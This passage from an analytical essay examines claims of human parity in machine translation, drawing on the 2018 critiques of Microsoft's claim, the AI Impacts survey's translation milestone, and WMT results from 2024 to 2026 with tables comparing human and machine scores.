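Toral raises another difficulty with his own approach. Most people who use machine translation are not translators, so perhaps parity should depend on whether these users notice a difference. The choice of judges can change the result. In his German-to-English test, the one non-translator preferred the machine translation to both human translations, by 59% to 22% and 66% to 19%. In the Czech re-test, non-professionals rated the machine and human translations about equal overall (41% to 38%), while professionals clearly preferred the human translation. In English-to-Russian, however, both translators and non-translators preferred the human translation by similar margins.

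Ordinary readers can judge fluency, but most of them need a translation because they cannot read the original. Someone reading that Suning and Apple had met frequently could not tell that the word "recently" was missing. Reader satisfaction is a reasonable test of whether a system is useful, but testing a claim that it translates as accurately as a professional requires judges who can compare the translation with the original.

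### Which human?

Toral contrasts translation with chess, where a computer showed its ability by beating the world champion under rules that made the winner clear. Translation has no world champion to beat, and it is unclear whether a machine should have to match an average professional or an outstanding one. Popel and colleagues suggest collecting human translations from several agencies, ideally at different prices. They expect that highly skilled translators with unlimited time would still beat any machine, but many clients cannot afford such work and buy more hurried translations.

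Researchers could then report which translators a system matches, and on which criterion, instead of announcing parity with "humans".

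## Did the critiques show that translation milestones had not been met, and have they been met since?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had defined the kind of human translator machines would have to match in a 2016 survey, two years before Microsoft's claim. It asked machine learning researchers when machines would produce translations "about as good as" those of a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". The machines had to do this "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chose to.

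AI Impacts' headline forecast was a 50% chance that this milestone would be feasible by 2024, a figure that combines two versions of the question. One version asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Its median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance, 7 for 50% and 15 for 90%, according to a 2023 blog post by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The 7-year answer corresponds to 2023.

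*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two later surveys that included the translation milestone, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a website that processes payments by 2028, and they expected the translation milestone sooner. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of the translation milestone, the forecast was about 2.7 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, but the change was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.26).

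A forecast of a future date does not show that the surveyed researchers thought machines still fell short in 2023. This is because Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks, including any they might have considered already achieved, and fitted each person's answers with a curve that covers only future dates.

The surveys also had two items about unfamiliar languages, which people sometimes confuse with this one. The first was translating a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single bilingual document. The second was translating speech in a new language after learning it from subtitled films. In 2016, the median forecasts for an even chance were 20 years for the first and 10 years for the second. The dispute over Microsoft's system has no bearing on either item, because that system learned from a very large amount of Chinese and English text.

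### What the critics could and could not refute

| | Microsoft's claim | The 2018 rebuttals | The survey milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which human? | Professionals hired through a vendor | The same professionals | A fluent bilingual with no skill in translation |
| Which languages? | Chinese into English | Chinese into English | Most popular languages |
| Which texts? | News, half of it translated from English | News, with the emphasis on articles written in Chinese | Most types of text |
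| Who judges? | Bilingual crowd workers, one sentence at a time | Mostly professional translators, with context | Not specified |

The critics showed that the machine's translations scored lower than a professional's. This is good evidence against the claim they were answering, which was about professionals, but it doesn't refute the milestone, which is about fluent amateurs. Assuming a fluent amateur would score lower than a professional, the machine could have scored between the two or below both. To refute the milestone, the critics would have needed a fluent amateur to translate the same articles, and none of the teams recruited one.

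Microsoft's result could not establish the milestone either, because even a perfect tie with professional translators would have covered only news in one direction. The English-to-German tie that remained in Toral's re-test and the Czech system's lead on adequacy add two more directions, but those texts were also news.

Microsoft's win over "non-professional" translations is very weak evidence that machine translation has matched fluent amateurs working unaided. The comparison looks more relevant because the translators seem to be amateurs, but there are doubts about who they were. They may have been professionals, or crowd workers relying on an online translation engine, and neither group would qualify.

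### A forecast scored on anecdotes

The Rethink Priorities post, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 32 of the 2016 forecasts as of February 2023. The author marked the translation milestone as not yet met. When asked why in the comments, the author cited what they called "questionable anecdata" from three friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did. Two were fluent in two languages but unskilled at translation, and the third had taken a university module in translation.

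The author also mentioned an organisation that still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese, but acknowledged that businesses might be slow to adopt AI. A third piece of evidence was that journalists at *Le Monde* edited the AI-assisted translations in its English edition, but that is a professional standard, well above the one in the survey. The post's table also shortens the item to "Translate as well as bilingual humans", which omits the humans' lack of skill and so makes the item sound harder to meet than it is.

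The friends were at least suitable people to compare against, but they were judging their own work from memory. In a fair test, they would have translated some pages, and other people would have compared the results without knowing which were which.

This one judgement noticeably affected the experts' overall score. The post used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. The author counted their translation forecast as 10%, the last probability they had reached by the cutoff. Marking the item as met would have raised their score by (0.9² − 0.1²)/32 = 0.025, to about 0.235, and removed more than half of their advantage over answering 50% every time.

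Still, the verdict was compatible with the forecast, since the experts had not expected even odds until later in 2023 or 2024.

### Machines against agencies in 2025

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text, have since replaced specialised translation systems at the top of WMT's rankings. In 2024, human translations were still in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) concluded that machine translation was "not solved yet".

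The 2025 evaluation was harder and broader. It covered news, social media, speech and fiction, plus school exercises and dialogues for some language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers used only original source texts, and they selected the documents that software predicted would be hardest to translate when they had enough material. Professional agencies supplied the human translations for 15 of the 16 pairs that people judged.

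For most language pairs, judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese, the scores are error penalties, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Judged by professional translators or experienced linguists* | | | |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Machine |
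| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Human |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Human |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Human |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | Tie |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Human |
| *Judged by paid crowd workers or university annotators* | | | |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Human |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Machine |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Machine |
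| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Machine |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Machine |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Machine |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Machine |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Machine |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | Machine |

Comparing one human translation with the best of many machine translations favours the machines, because the top-ranked one may have been lucky. But luck doesn't explain the overall pattern, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked above the human translation in eight language pairs, tied with it in two and ranked below it in five.

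The choice of judges may explain more. The human translation came first or tied for first in five of the six pairs in the upper group, but in only one of the nine in the lower group. If the type of judge made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise about once in a hundred times (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.011). The critics of 2018 would have predicted this split, but the comparison can't establish its cause, because it was not planned in advance and the two groups also cover different languages and translation agencies.

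In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers also favoured literal machine translations and ranked human translations lower when they departed from the reference. WMT's judges in 2025 worked from the source text, so a reference could not have biased them, but they may still have preferred literal wording.

A re-annotation of the Serbian translations suggests that the crowd's ratings were careless but that the machine's lead was real. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation found that the original judges had overlooked words that don't exist and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions, and Gemini's translations again clearly beat the human ones on both errors and overall score. The human translations had slightly more exceptionally idiomatic passages (about 4.2%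 of words, against roughly 3.5% for Gemini). The new annotations were more careful than the crowd's, but they reflect only one person's judgement.

The evaluation follows the 2020 recommendation to use original source texts. It mostly follows the recommendation to evaluate documents, because judges scored passages of roughly 100 words with the surrounding text in view. It used professional judges, as recommended, for only some languages. Contrary to the recommendations, it doesn't separate fluency from adequacy, so a machine could score higher overall even if its writing was less fluent.

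The human translations also varied in quality. Ten machine systems had higher average scores than the human translation into Chinese, and nine had higher scores than the one into Russian. Software also scored the human translations into Russian lower than those into any other language tested. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the agencies' work did not necessarily receive the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. The results therefore show that machines often beat the translations an agency delivers for a test set, but not that they beat professionals at their best.

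### What this means for the amateur milestone

A weak agency translation is a poor benchmark for professional quality but a reasonable substitute for a fluent amateur's work. The 2025 results are therefore more relevant to the survey milestone than to Microsoft's original claim.

They include all three difficult languages named in the survey. The best machine translations scored higher than the agency's into Chinese and Czech, and only 1.5 points lower into Egyptian Arabic. A single annotator judged the Czech translations, so that result is weak by itself, but professionals had already preferred a much older Czech system to a human translator on adequacy. Even where the agencies led, the gap was often small enough that an untrained bilingual might well have done no better than the machine.

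None of the 2025 language pairs included Spanish or French, software alone scored the translations into Hindi, and the human evaluation had no legal or medical documents. There is little reason to expect machines to do worse in Spanish and French than in Czech, since they have much more text to learn from. Their performance on specialised documents is less certain, but an amateur would struggle with those too.

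Machines had probably reached the amateur milestone by 2025, although nobody has directly compared them with fluent amateurs. The survey counts a milestone as "feasible" once a lab is less than a year from having a good enough system, so if a lab had one in 2025, the milestone became feasible by some point in 2024. The forecast of 2024 looks about right, and may have been slightly late.

### Fiction and smaller languages

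Fiction received the highest scores of any type of text in 2025. The best system for each language usually scored above 94 on fiction translated from English. These scores are weak evidence about literary translation as publishers understand it, because the English source was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The organisers also selected the news and social media texts for difficulty, but not the story. Kocmi and colleagues add that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice.

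The Japanese source, two short stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō from 1938 and 1942, was more demanding. Professional translators judged the Chinese versions, and the human translation came first across all types of text in that language pair. Most people would probably not read the survey's phrase "most types of text" as requiring a machine to match a published literary translator, but a milestone for professional quality would have to include literary translation.

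Results for smaller languages varied widely. Gemini outscored the human translation in Bhojpuri, spoken mainly in India and Nepal, but was almost 10 points behind in Icelandic. In Maasai, an East African language, even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100, and machines often produced Swahili instead, so Gemini's 0.2-point lead there is not evidence of quality. The judges' scores for Maasai also correlated poorly with one another (0.17), and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) likewise found that agreement among human judges is much lower for languages with few resources.

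These failures would count against any claim that machines match human translators in general, but not against the survey milestone, which covers only popular languages.

### Fewer human translations to compare with in 2026

WMT changed its method again in 2026, planning to have people judge every submitted system by comparing translations instead of using software to eliminate most systems first (WMT, 2026). But *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16 language pairs, and only 6 had human translations, some of which were corrected machine output.

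Kanojia and colleagues re-analysed the released ratings, which came from 383 annotators. Human translations made from scratch had the highest average rating among the 44 entries. The comparison is unfair, however, because the human average covers at most six language pairs, while many of the machine averages include other pairs.

Human translations can be roughly compared with some of the strongest machine systems by measuring both against PseudoRef, a set of machine translations that Kanojia's team entered. Software had chosen them from the output of seven models. On the passages they shared, the from-scratch human translations scored 5.7 points higher than PseudoRef. In the six language pairs with human translations, six of the strongest machine systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged about 5.3 points higher than PseudoRef (weighting each pair by its number of passages),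 which would put them close to a tie with the human translations.

If every document counts equally, humans lead PseudoRef by 11.3 points and the machines lead it by about 8.8. Each spoken document was a single item, while a software document could supply up to 37, so this averaging gives much more weight to speech, where PseudoRef was weakest. The two leads also come from different sets of passages, and perhaps a different mix of languages. The figures are consistent with anything from a tie between humans and machines to a modest human lead, and they concern professional quality, a higher standard than the survey's.

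The averaging method also changes how corrected machine translations rank against the participating systems. They came eighth, behind six of those systems, when every passage counted equally, and second when every document counted equally. Läubli and colleagues' rule about evaluating documents does not determine which average to use.

Software is still a poor substitute for the missing human translations and judges. While building PseudoRef, Kanojia and colleagues found that a selector based on standard quality scores had apparently chosen text in the wrong language for 154 of 3,277 documents, though nine of these, in Indonesian, were false alarms. The wrong-language text was often fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh or Belarusian. The main automatic score's ranking of the seven models that supplied PseudoRef's translations also had almost no correlation with the human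 judges' ranking (0.07).
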